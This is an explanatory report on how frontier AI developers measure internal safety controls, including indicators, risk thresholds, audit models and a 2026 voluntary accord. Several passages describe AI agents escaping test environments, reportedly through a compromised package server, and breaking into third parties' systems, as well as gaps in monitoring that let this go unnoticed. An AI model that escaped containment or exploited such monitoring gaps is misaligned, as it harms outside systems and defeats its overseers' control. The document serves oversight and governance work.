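# Measurable indicators for internal safety controls at AI developers

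## What are safety controls and indicators, and why are AI developers adopting them?

An internal control is a procedure or technical safeguard inside a company that prevents, detects or corrects a specified failure. Banks use them to stop one clerk from both approving and sending a payment, and refineries use them to stop tanks from overfilling. Since September 2026, several frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have publicly promised to use such controls for model safety, have insiders and outsiders test the controls, and send the results to a board committee.

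Directors on such a committee will mostly see indicators rather than network logs. An indicator is a number that stands in for something hard to observe directly, such as how well a safeguard would work against a model that tried to get around it.

### A rule and the control behind it

Any company that tests AI agents needs a rule that an agent under test may not reach the open internet. An agent is a model that can use tools to run code, open files and send requests to other computers. Developers test how well their agents can break into computer systems, and they run those tests in a closed environment because an agent that got out could attack a real network. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models got into third parties' systems after reaching the internet from a test environment, and Meta and OpenAI have disclosed incidents of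 their own. The arrangement described next is hypothetical.

The control enforces the rule written in the policy. It consists of a firewall that blocks every outgoing connection except those to a short list of approved addresses, a monitor that logs each attempt and raises an alarm, and a switch that ends the run when the alarm sounds. The control has an owner, one named person who is responsible for it. The engineer in charge of test infrastructure is a reasonable choice, unlike the researcher waiting for the test results.

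Evidence that the control works comes from the firewall's settings, a record of who changed them and when, the monitor's logs, and, most importantly, planted attempts. Before each run, a script tries to contact an outside server that the company owns, and the control should block the attempt and set off the alarm. The indicator is the share of planted attempts in a month that the control blocks and reports. If even one attempt gets through, the company stops every run in that environment, the owner finds the cause, and someone other than the owner repeats the check before testing resumes.

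Many written controls are very different from this. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes guidelines for model providers. Under control A&A-01, a company establishes, documents, approves and maintains policies for audit and assurance, and reviews them at least once a year. This is sensible, but a company can satisfy the control with a well-kept document that doesn't show whether an agent can get out. If a company tells its board that it has implemented 95% of its controls, the firewall and the annual policy review may each count as one control.

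### What the numbers measure

A key performance indicator (KPI) is a number that management tracks to judge whether an activity meets its goal. For a team that tests agents, it might be the share of planned tests finished before a model's release date. That share can be high even in a month when the firewall was down. A key risk indicator (KRI) is a measurable proxy for the size of a risk. One example is the model's score on a test of hacking skill, since a more skilled agent is more likely to find a way out and would do more damage if it did. A key control indicator (KCI) is a measurable proxy for how well a safeguard works. For the firewall, it is the share of planted escape attempts that the firewall stops. The KRI can rise from one model to the next while the KCI stays flat, so a committee that saw only the KCI would miss the increase in risk.

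Some indicators are hard to interpret. Suppose the monitor logs 40 blocked attempts in one month and 120 in the next. The newer agents may be more inclined to overstep their limits, which would mean the risk has grown. A software update may instead have let the monitor catch attempts it used to miss, which would mean the control has improved. Or the company may have run three times as many tests. Planted attempts avoid this ambiguity because the company knows how many it made.

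Leading indicators track the state of safeguards before harm occurs, such as the share of test runs that began with a successful firewall check. Lagging indicators count failures that have already happened, such as confirmed escapes. Lagging indicators are harder to dispute, but they come late, and for rare events they are zero most of the time. A company could go six months without recording an escape because its firewall is sound or because its monitor is broken. Not all developers use these terms the same way. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) has a section on "leading indicators of high-risk capabilities", which are early signs of what a model can do and so are closer to KRIs than to measures of a safeguard.

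Auditors assess a control's design effectiveness, which is whether it would work if people followed it, and its operating effectiveness, which is whether people did follow it and it worked over a period. Suppose the list of approved addresses includes a server that supplies software packages to the tests and fetches any package it lacks from the public internet. An agent could send messages out through that server even while the firewall works as configured, which would be a failure of design. If an engineer instead opens the firewall on a Friday to fix a fault and forgets to close it until Monday, the failure is in operation rather than design. Planted attempts test only the routes that the company thought of, so the KCI can stay at 100% all year while the route through the package server remains open.

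### Two models that companies borrow

Companies designing a system of controls usually start from *Internal Control – Integrated Framework*, from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a body of American accounting and finance associations. The framework has five components and 17 principles, and it is used well beyond accounting. For example, WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, structured its accountability framework around those components and principles.

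The five components are the control environment, risk assessment, control activities, information and communication, and monitoring. In the internet example, the firewall is only a control activity. The control environment covers whether executives back the engineer who halts a test two days before a launch. Risk assessment is the judgement about which agents could do harm outside, and how much. Information and communication covers whether an alarm at three in the morning reaches someone with the authority to act, and monitoring covers whether anybody still checks the firewall a year after it was installed. A developer could have an excellent firewall and still fail on the other four components. COSO's principles are general enough to fit both a UN agency and a bank, but that generality means they supply no measures. The company still has to decide which numbers to collect and how good they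 have to be.

COSO describes the components of a control system, while the Three Lines Model, from the Institute of Internal Auditors, sets out who does what. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) summarizes the model. The first line delivers the company's products and is ultimately responsible for managing their risks. The second line provides expertise to the first, monitors it and challenges it. The third line is internal audit, a team independent of senior management that reports directly to the board on whether risk management and controls are adequate and effective. Outside auditors and supervisory authorities are separate from all three lines. According to Schuett, most listed companies have adopted the model, and it is especially common in finance, though it has its critics.

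For the internet rule, the first line is the infrastructure team that runs the firewall. A security or risk team in the second line would write the rule, monitor the monthly figures and raise concerns when they worsen. Internal audit would later check the records for a sample of runs from the past quarter, repeat some planted attempts of its own, and report the results to the directors without first clearing them with the executive who wants the model released.

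Schuett's argument that frontier developers need an internal audit team rests partly on evidence from other fields. He cites studies that associate internal audit with stronger internal controls and better fraud prevention, though this may be because well-run companies are more likely to pay for good auditors. He also acknowledges that audit adds friction, that senior management can capture it, and that it helps only to the extent that auditors can recognise bad practices. The last limit is probably the most serious for AI, since an auditor trained on payment systems may not think to ask about the package server.

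Developers also choose which level of control to audit. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) distinguishes audits of controls at the model, system and company governance levels. An audit of the internet rule could check whether the agent tries to leave (model), whether the firewall holds (system), or whether anyone ends the run when the alarm sounds (governance). The board can infer little about the other two levels from a clean result on one.

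### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of commitments subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for artificial intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, whose chips much of the industry uses to train and run its models.

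Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the Accord's four "layers of controls and audits". CNA, citing a White House statement, reported that the administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December and agreed dates for those layers.

| Layer | What the companies promised | Date agreed on 3 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) in training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats; keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways | Announce a process for implementing the controls by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards for them by 31 January 2027 |
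| Internal team | Ensure that controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended and that problems get fixed | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended | Hire by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the work, receive reports from the control teams and from internal and external auditors, ensure that problems get fixed | "Will aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

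The rule about test agents belongs to the first layer. The text contains no metric, pass mark or testing method. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* lists other omissions, including auditor qualifications, independence standards and a duty to publish results. Kumari's *US AI accord* adds that the signatories will have no common auditor. They did agree to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices, which could lead to shared measures, but until then each company picks its own.

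Two features of the drafting affect what directors will eventually learn. First, the second and third layers both use the phrase "operating as intended", which describes operating effectiveness rather than design. An assessor who followed the wording literally could pass the firewall with the open package server, because that firewall operates as its owner intended. A good assessor would also examine the design, but the wording doesn't require it. Second, the fourth layer mentions internal auditors, which suggests that the drafters had something like the third line in mind, yet the second layer doesn't require the internal team to be independent of management. A company could satisfy that layer with a risk team that reports to the same executive as the engineers it checks.

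The order of the dates is also a little odd. Schuett defines an audit as a comparison of something with criteria that already exist, but the companies are to hire their auditors a month before their minimum standards are due. That may do no harm if the auditors spend January planning. The commitment on the board committee is the weakest, since the companies only "will aim" to hold the meeting. The White House statement names SpaceX where the Accord names xAI. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, accurately calls these "official deadlines" for a "nonbinding accord".

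### Why developers signed

The Accord creates no penalties, such as fines for missed dates, and no supervising agency or certification. Trump called it "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that it fills a gap left by the lack of federal legislation, which Trump opposes and on which Congress is at an impasse. The companies presumably prefer a promise they can carry out in their own way to a statute, though the signatories acknowledged in the text that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

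The promise can have consequences even without penalties. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), expects that voluntary commitments can come to shape what counts as reasonable conduct, including for companies that never signed. That could matter to companies facing lawsuits. Duball mentions a class action against OpenAI over one of the 2026 incidents, and a warning in Anthropic's stock-market prospectus about "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) reports that one of the task force's leaders is the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices. He has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies, partly to look for unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). A developer that announces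 a control and then neglects it may therefore run some legal risk, though how much is unclear.

Governments are asking for incident reports and independent testing as well as controls. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) says the task force told developers in October to report incidents. Those reports would give officials a lagging indicator of sorts. In November ten AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, joined Canada, France and four other countries in the "Paris call for AI safety and security". The companies agreed to permit some independent testing, to give early warnings and to shut systems down when things go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google and Meta have not signed and that enforcement of the declaration is also unclear.

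If the companies keep to their dates, their board committees will meet by the end of January 2027. At that point the internal team will be a few weeks old, the auditor will have barely started, and the companies will have only just put minimum standards in place. The directors will receive a page of figures, which may include a result such as the firewall stopping 98% of planted attempts. They will have to decide what that result means for a release date or a budget, and most of them could not inspect the firewall themselves. They therefore need to know whether numbers can show that the safeguards work.

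## How is a risk turned into a threshold that triggers action?

A threshold is the value of an indicator at which a stated action becomes due. Whether a firewall that stops 98% of planted attempts is good enough for a release, for example, depends on how many real attempts the company expects, what a successful attempt could do, and how much harm the company will accept. It makes sense to set the threshold early, because people tend to judge the same result more leniently when a launch is close.

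The research organisation SaferAI has published a method for deriving thresholds in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). The method is adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) has since used it as the benchmark for assessing developers' policies.

### From a risk tolerance to a required safeguard

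The method starts with a risk tolerance, the level of risk a company has decided not to exceed. Campos and colleagues want companies to state it as probability times severity over a period, for example as a limit on the yearly chance of a given sum in economic damage. Where severity is hard to price, a company can describe the harm in words and put a number only on its probability. One of their examples is at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

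In aviation, regulators decide how much risk is acceptable. The US Federal Aviation Administration accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single plane. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the risk tolerance for AI too, through a democratically legitimate process. In the meantime, they ask each developer to write down its own tolerance and consult the public about it. In early 2025, they found no developer that had done so.

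The company then models the path to harm by breaking it into steps whose probabilities someone can estimate. The nuclear and aviation industries combine two kinds of diagram to do this. An event tree starts from an initiating event and follows what could happen next. For the test agent in the previous section, it would start when the agent tries to contact an outside server and branch on whether the firewall blocks the attempt, whether the alarm sounds and whether anyone ends the run. A fault tree starts from the failure, here an agent on the open internet, and works back to its possible causes, such as the package server or a firewall left open.

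A path to harm that nobody has thought of gets no threshold, so Campos and colleagues also want insiders and outsiders to probe each model without a fixed list of dangers. In their example, a model that can read very long inputs could help with a biological weapon by using documents the user supplies, even if it learned nothing dangerous in training. A risk model that considered only the training data would need revision.

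The company uses the risk model to set thresholds for its key risk indicators (KRIs), which are mostly scores on tests of dangerous capability. To tie these scores to real-world risk, Campos and colleagues suggest a Delphi survey, in which experts give estimates, see one another's answers and revise their own. The company might ask them which hacking task a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's odds of getting malware into an S&P 500 company by 10 percentage points. Tasks chosen this way make up the test. Developers should also watch indicators outside the company, such as growing use of language models by criminals.

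The company sets thresholds for the key control indicators (KCIs) last. For each KRI threshold, it works out how well its safeguards must perform to keep the remaining risk within the tolerance. Any two of the three quantities (tolerance, KRI threshold and KCI threshold) determine the third. If the company can't reach the required KCI threshold, Campos and colleagues say it must pause development until it can.

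They illustrate such a pair with a fictional rule. If a model solves 60% of Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges, the company must reach level 3 on a published scale of protection against theft, to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. In a footnote, they acknowledge that establishing such links with current methods "remains challenging".

Testing also has to continue during training, since a model may do harm before its release. Campos and colleagues want the tests to estimate the upper bound of what a model can do, using at least as much effort as a real attacker would. Otherwise a model could cross a threshold without anyone noticing.

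### Three kinds of control indicator

Campos and colleagues group KCIs by the kind of safeguard they measure. Containment indicators cover access to the model, including theft of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). They also cover whether an agent can escape, measured for example by the share of staged escape attempts that a firewall stops. Security is often hard to express on a continuous scale, and companies may then use levels instead, but Campos and colleagues consider those valid only if outsiders audit them.

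Deployment indicators cover misuse and accidents once people are using the model. A company could count how many jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) succeed in a test, or how many jailbroken interactions occur per month in real use.

The third kind measures what Campos and colleagues call assurance processes. Once a model is capable of serious harm, a capability test can no longer show that it is safe, so the company needs positive evidence that it won't cause harm. One possible indicator is the share of a neural network's components that researchers can reverse-engineer to a set standard of accuracy. Campos and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated a process that gives high assurance for large language models, so for the most dangerous models the method required a KCI that no company knew how to meet.

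### An invented example

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose a developer expects 200 serious attempts a year to use its model in attacks on large companies. The defined harm is an attack that costs the victim more than a set sum. An attempt that passes the safeguards has a 2% chance of causing that harm, and the developer's tolerance is 0.04 such events a year, or one every 25 years. The expected number of events is

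attempts per year × share that pass × chance of harm after passing.

If *s* is the share of attempts that pass, the developer needs 200 × *s* × 0.02 ≤ 0.04, so at most 1% of attempts, or two a year, can pass.

The 2% comes from the risk model. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of finding a flaw in the victim's software, then a 40% chance of getting in through it, a 20% chance of spreading through the network unnoticed and a 50% chance of doing enough damage to count. The product of these chances is 2%. If a stronger AI model doubles the chance of getting in to 80% and the chance of spreading to 40%, the product rises to 8%.

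The developer now needs 200 × *s* × 0.08 ≤ 0.04, so at most 0.25% of attempts may get through, or one every two years. If it releases the stronger model with the old safeguards, it should expect 0.16 events a year, four times its tolerance, even though the KCI hasn't changed. Suppose experts judge that a model reaches the 8% level when it scores 60% on a test of breaking into networks and spreading through them. The developer would then not release a model with that score until it could show that no more than 0.25% of attempts get through.

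Developers can also use the same formula to find the most capable model that a given safeguard allows. If the best available safeguard lets 0.5% of attempts pass, the chance of harm after passing must be at most 4%, so the developer can't release the 8% model. Campos and colleagues expect companies to need to solve for capability more often than for safeguards, because few safeguards exist against the gravest risks and capability is the main thing a developer can still change.

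The tolerance of 0.04 may also be part of a larger overall tolerance, which Campos and colleagues compare to a budget that a company divides among capabilities. A developer that wants to push coding ability could allocate more of its overall tolerance to cyber risk if it allocated less elsewhere.

### What developers have published

Developers' policies mostly state thresholds in words. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has four. One applies when a model can significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. Another applies to new kinds of weapons, when a model can replace one of the few specialists, perhaps hundreds worldwide, whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. A third covers misaligned systems that could carry out sabotage in high-stakes settings, and the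 fourth covers models that automate research, especially AI research.

The research threshold is the most quantitative. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in pace for reasons that plausibly include automation. Doubling means that two years' progress happens in one. For example, if models' effective scale normally grew by a factor of 9 each year, it would now grow by a factor of 81. Anthropic has reworded this definition twice since February and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

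Anthropic used to publish more numbers. Its first policy required testers to use 1% of a model's computing budget to draw out its abilities, and to leave a sixfold margin of scale before the next threshold. In October 2024 the company replaced both figures with general requirements, saying the science couldn't yet support a precise margin. Its page of policy updates notes that the tests in one area hadn't been designed to establish the margin (Anthropic, 2026). Some measurable targets remain for safeguards. Anthropic wants its own testers to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report weaknesses, and the jailbreaks each side finds can be counted.

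OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI doesn't tie this threshold to a test score. It defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't say what probability of such harm is acceptable, which a complete risk tolerance would need.

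OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines actions more clearly than thresholds. A model that reaches High in cybersecurity needs safeguards before external release. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, calls the High cyber threshold "pretty vague" and warns that models may greatly strengthen human hackers before they automate anything. It also says the framework is unclear about how much assurance a safeguard against misuse must provide.

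OpenAI had to apply the Critical threshold in 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on test results and expert assessments, the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model then in preparation. By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company had concluded that Astra met the threshold and needed stronger safeguards. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described pausing internal training, holding back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and requiring a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

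So a verbal threshold can at least accompany expensive action, but it is hard to say how much of that action the threshold caused, because OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also cites the July breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI also writes the standard for ending a halt at Critical and can rewrite the framework. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was doing so and that its new monitoring added about 20% in computing costs.

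Google DeepMind (2025) also uses named levels, called Critical Capability Levels, to identify the threats that call for its strictest governance. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains. It says that it applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical level and explicitly decides whether a risk is acceptable. METR, which evaluates AI models, compares twelve policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, including Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, and lists capability thresholds as a common element. OpenAI says Meta's framework informed its own criteria for which dangers to track, including the criterion that a danger be measurable.

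xAI was the exception. In its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* of December 2025, xAI (2025) made deployment conditional on two numbers. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal test about biology and chemistry, and it had to be dishonest in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. xAI (2026) no longer publishes either limit. In the version that took effect on 30 June, the company promises to proceed only if risks are "determined to be acceptable". It also refers to risk tiers and safety margins, without giving values for them.

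Losing the MASK limit matters less than it seems, because xAI hadn't published a risk model connecting its limits to a tolerated amount of harm, and a model that lied under pressure 49% of the time would have passed. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique of an earlier version with the same limit, argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophic misalignment. Still, outsiders could have checked a model against the MASK limit, which they can't do when xAI determines what is acceptable.

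| Framework | Form of the threshold | Action named |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Verbal, with some figures for automated research | Keep or add protections and report on risk; delay only in two scenarios that depend on competitors |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Verbal, with some figures for self-improvement | High: meet set standards for security and, in most areas, safeguards; Critical: halt development until standards exist |
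| Google DeepMind, updated April 2026 | Named capability levels | Apply safeguards before a critical level; decide whether the risk is acceptable |
| xAI, December 2025 | Numerical: under 1 in 20 restricted questions answered, under 1 in 2 dishonest on MASK | Deploy only within the limits |
| xAI, June 2026 | Verbal: risks "determined to be acceptable" | Otherwise don't proceed; options include restricting access, adding controls or reassessing |

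Numerical thresholds may return in another form. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed shared limits on capability, measured by perplexity and other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next words in a text. To go past the first limit, a company would have to meet criteria centred on whether people can still monitor the model. This has the same if-then structure as SaferAI's pairs, with perplexity as the key risk indicator (KRI) and monitoring as the control.

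OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published values because they come from its internal code. Predicting text well is also very different from breaking into a hospital's network, and someone would have to model how one leads to the other before a perplexity limit corresponded to any particular risk.

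### Anthropic's commitment to pause

A developer can weaken a threshold by weakening the action it triggers, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Anthropic had previously described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk "below acceptable levels", which implied that it would pause if its safeguards fell behind. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the version of 24 February dropped that language.

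The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being on course to cause a global catastrophe. The second version also said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Despite these exceptions, many readers thought the promise to pause was binding and felt misled when Anthropic dropped it.

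Under its current policy, Anthropic commits to delay in two scenarios, both involving models that cross the threshold for automated research. If it has a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models can make strong arguments of this kind, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. It makes no commitment to delay if one competitor is close behind and careless, which may be the most likely case. In April the company clarified that it can still pause whenever it chooses.

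Anthropic's reason is that one company can't control the total risk. Suppose that, in the invented example, a rival offers an equally strong model with no safeguards. Attackers who can switch will use the rival's model, and 200 attempts a year with an 8% success rate will cause 16 events whatever the first developer does. By pausing, the careful company would lose its influence and its safety research without making anyone much safer. Williams and Freund also report the argument that burdensome thresholds had given Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed them.

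Events just before the change suggest that this second problem was real. On 10 February, Anthropic stated that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated research at the time, which was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. It added that ruling this out was becoming hard and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, the new policy replaced that threshold with a higher one, and Anthropic no longer had to produce the detailed case on misalignment risk that crossing the old one would have required. The timing doesn't prove that the difficulty caused the change, but it shows that a developer's obligations can depend heavily on a threshold that nobody can measure well.

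Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will copy its weaker promise without the new reports and public safety goals that came with it. They are still fairly positive, because Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and because they prefer an honest policy to a pause they never expected to happen. Their preference for honesty seems right, but Anthropic's plan for high-stakes sabotage is now mainly to describe its models' capabilities, its monitoring and the risk level in a report. That threshold triggers disclosure, whereas SaferAI's method would require a better safeguard or a halt.

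Companies may also pause voluntarily. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, which the company said was unrelated to any safety incidents. Outsiders have no threshold for judging whether six weeks was enough.

### The guesses inside the numbers

Cyber misuse is probably the risk best suited to quantitative modelling, and SaferAI takes its main examples from it. Analysts can split an attack into steps, test a model on several of them and compare the results with what criminals can already do. In the invented example, the stronger model helps attackers break in and spread through the network, so the developer knows where to aim its safeguards. Campos and colleagues suggest using scaling laws, which predict a model's abilities from the resources used to train it, to estimate, while there is still time to build safeguards,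 which KRI thresholds the next model will cross.

The objection is that the decisive inputs are experts' guesses. A developer can estimate the number of attempts from its logs, at least for those it notices, and can test how many get through. But experts have to guess the 2% chance of harm, because it describes events that have happened rarely or never. Suppose their range is 0.5% to 8%. The permitted share of attempts that get through then runs from 4% down to 0.25%. If the number of attempts could also be anywhere from 100 to 400, the range widens to between 8% and about 0.13%. A developer in a hurry could choose a convenient figure within that range and present it as the result of a calculation.

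Attackers make matters worse because they adapt. A safeguard that fails completely for almost four days a year and works perfectly the rest of the time would let through 1% of attempts if they arrived evenly. But attempts won't arrive evenly, because people share jailbreaks that work, and most of a year's attempts could fall in those four days. The inputs are weaker still for loss of control, because there is no stream of attempts to count. xAI published a numerical limit for such scenarios even while calling them "speculative and difficult to precisely specify".

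The reply is that verbal thresholds depend on the same guesses but leave them unstated. Campos and colleagues point out that a developer without a stated risk tolerance still sets one through its choice of safeguards, but most outsiders can't tell what it is. When OpenAI decides that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk, or Anthropic accepts an argument as "strong", someone has formed a view about how many attackers there are, how often they will succeed and how much harm is too much. If the developer in the example accepts a safeguard that lets 1% of attempts through, it accepts 0.04 events a year on its own estimates, even if nobody calculates that figure. Once the figures are written down, a director who believes that the chance of harm is 8% can see where she disagrees and ask for evidence on that point.

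This reply rebuts the claim that using words avoids guessing, but it doesn't make the guesses any better, and a figure such as 0.04 can look more certain than it is. The sensible course is to publish the range, set the threshold near its cautious end, and relax it only when evidence narrows the range. For the stronger model in the example, that means a limit of 0.25% or lower, so the developer would have to show that at most one serious attempt in 400 gets past its safeguards.

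## How can a company measure whether a safety control works?

The developer in the invented example had to show that at most one serious attempt in 400 gets past its safeguards. It can't measure that rate directly, because most attempts that get past a safeguard go unnoticed. It can measure related things, such as how much activity its monitors examine, how many planted violations they catch and how long its staff take to respond. It then needs some arithmetic and a few assumptions to estimate the rate from these measurements.

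Developers have no agreed set of indicators for safety controls. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a "lack of stable scientific consensus" across the field. The seven indicators below are a reasonable starting set for a company whose agents can run code and use tools.

### Seven candidate indicators

| Indicator | Numerator | Denominator | Likely misreading |
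|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring coverage | Agent runs that a monitor examined | All agent runs with access to tools | Treating the unexamined runs as harmless |
| Detection rate on planted cases | Planted violations that the monitor caught | All planted violations | Assuming the same rate for tricks that nobody planted |
| Time to detect | Total hours from the start of each violation to its discovery | Violations found | Forgetting the violations that nobody found |
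| Time to contain | Total hours from each discovery to the end of the activity | Violations contained | Stopping the clock at the first countermeasure |
| Overdue fixes | Safety fixes past their deadline | All open safety fixes | Assuming that a closed fix works |
| Exceptions granted | Runs with permission to skip a required control | All runs that the control should cover | Taking zero as a sign of obedience, when staff may have stopped asking |
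| Releases before tests were complete | Models released, inside or outside the company, with a required test unfinished | All models released | Assuming that the finished tests looked for the right failures |

Most problems with measuring a control come from the choice of denominator. If cyber tests make up 2% of a company's agent runs, the company can leave all of them unmonitored and still report 98% coverage. OpenAI had a gap of this kind in July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says the company had focused its monitoring on internal coding rather than on research. The incident began in cyber evaluations where the monitors for misaligned behaviour weren't running, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* (2026). A company should report coverage separately for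 each kind of work, starting with the kinds where an agent could do the most damage.

The same incident shows why marking a fix as closed does little to prove that it works. On 5 July, OpenAI's responders found that agents had taken control of a server that supplied software packages to the tests. They took the server offline, made changes over two days, and let the cyber evaluations resume on 7 July. A table of overdue fixes would presumably have shown no problem that evening, but just after midnight UTC, agents reached the public internet through the rebuilt server. A fix should count as closed only after someone other than its author has attacked the repaired system and failed to get through.

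A company should count exceptions to a control because each one is a decision to run without it. Since the incident, OpenAI has let some research workloads fetch live internet content only case by case, so it could count those permissions and track how long each one lasts. Duration matters because an exception that never expires in effect changes the rule. The count alone can mislead, since a one-hour exception for a harmless spreadsheet task counts the same as a month-long one for a hacking test.

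A company can finish every required test before a release and still miss a problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff a model built for long tasks. The model failed in ways that the existing pre-deployment tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access. If staff got the model only after the tests were done, a count of releases made before required tests were finished would have stayed at zero. The case also shows why that count should include internal releases. It may need to include training runs too, since OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues.

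### When the clock starts and stops

Time to detect and time to contain each have several possible values for the July incident, depending on which events a company picks, even though they look like the most objective of the seven indicators.

Agents reached the internet on 8 July and a security tool raised the decisive alert on 19 July, so detection took 11 days. But agents had already used the package server to reach the internet on 26 May, and detection took 54 days if measured from then. An internal team had observed some of the forbidden internet access around that date, so one could also argue that OpenAI detected the problem almost immediately and did nothing effective about it.

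An indicator that measures only the time to the first automatic alert would have given OpenAI a good score for late June, even though staff did not stop the agents. The agents took over the package server on 26 June, and a monitoring tool alerted staff the next day. The responders traced the activity to a cyber evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it, and the server stayed up until the agents' own traffic overloaded it on 4 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this alert among the signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

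The time to contain an incident is ambiguous in the same way. OpenAI began blocking the agents on 20 July, one day after the decisive alert. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all workloads using the family of research models involved, but on 29 July they shut down one more version they had since identified. Time to contain was therefore one day if measured to the start of blocking, or ten days if measured to the last shutdown.

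A company could sensibly measure detection time from the first unauthorised action, as investigators later reconstruct it, to the point when a person with the authority to halt the run understands what is happening. Containment time would then run until the last affected system is off. These definitions give longer times than the alternatives, but they are closer to what a director wants to know.

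In August, OpenAI said it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging concerning activity. For likely violations of a critical security boundary, responders then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. These targets are useful for the response team, but they don't cover the time before the monitors flag something, so OpenAI could meet both even if a violation went unnoticed for 11 days.

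The average time to detect violations can also mislead, because it can rise when a company searches more thoroughly. Suppose a company finds ten violations in a quarter, each after one hour, then searches its old logs with a better monitor and discovers two more, each 60 days old. The average jumps from one hour to about ten days. The median stays at one hour, which hides the two worst cases. Reporting the median together with the longest time avoids most of the confusion, although neither number includes violations the company has not yet found.

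### From incidents found to incidents that happened

The number of incidents in a board report depends on how many occurred and on how well the company looked. The basic relation is

incidents found = true incidents × coverage × detection rate.

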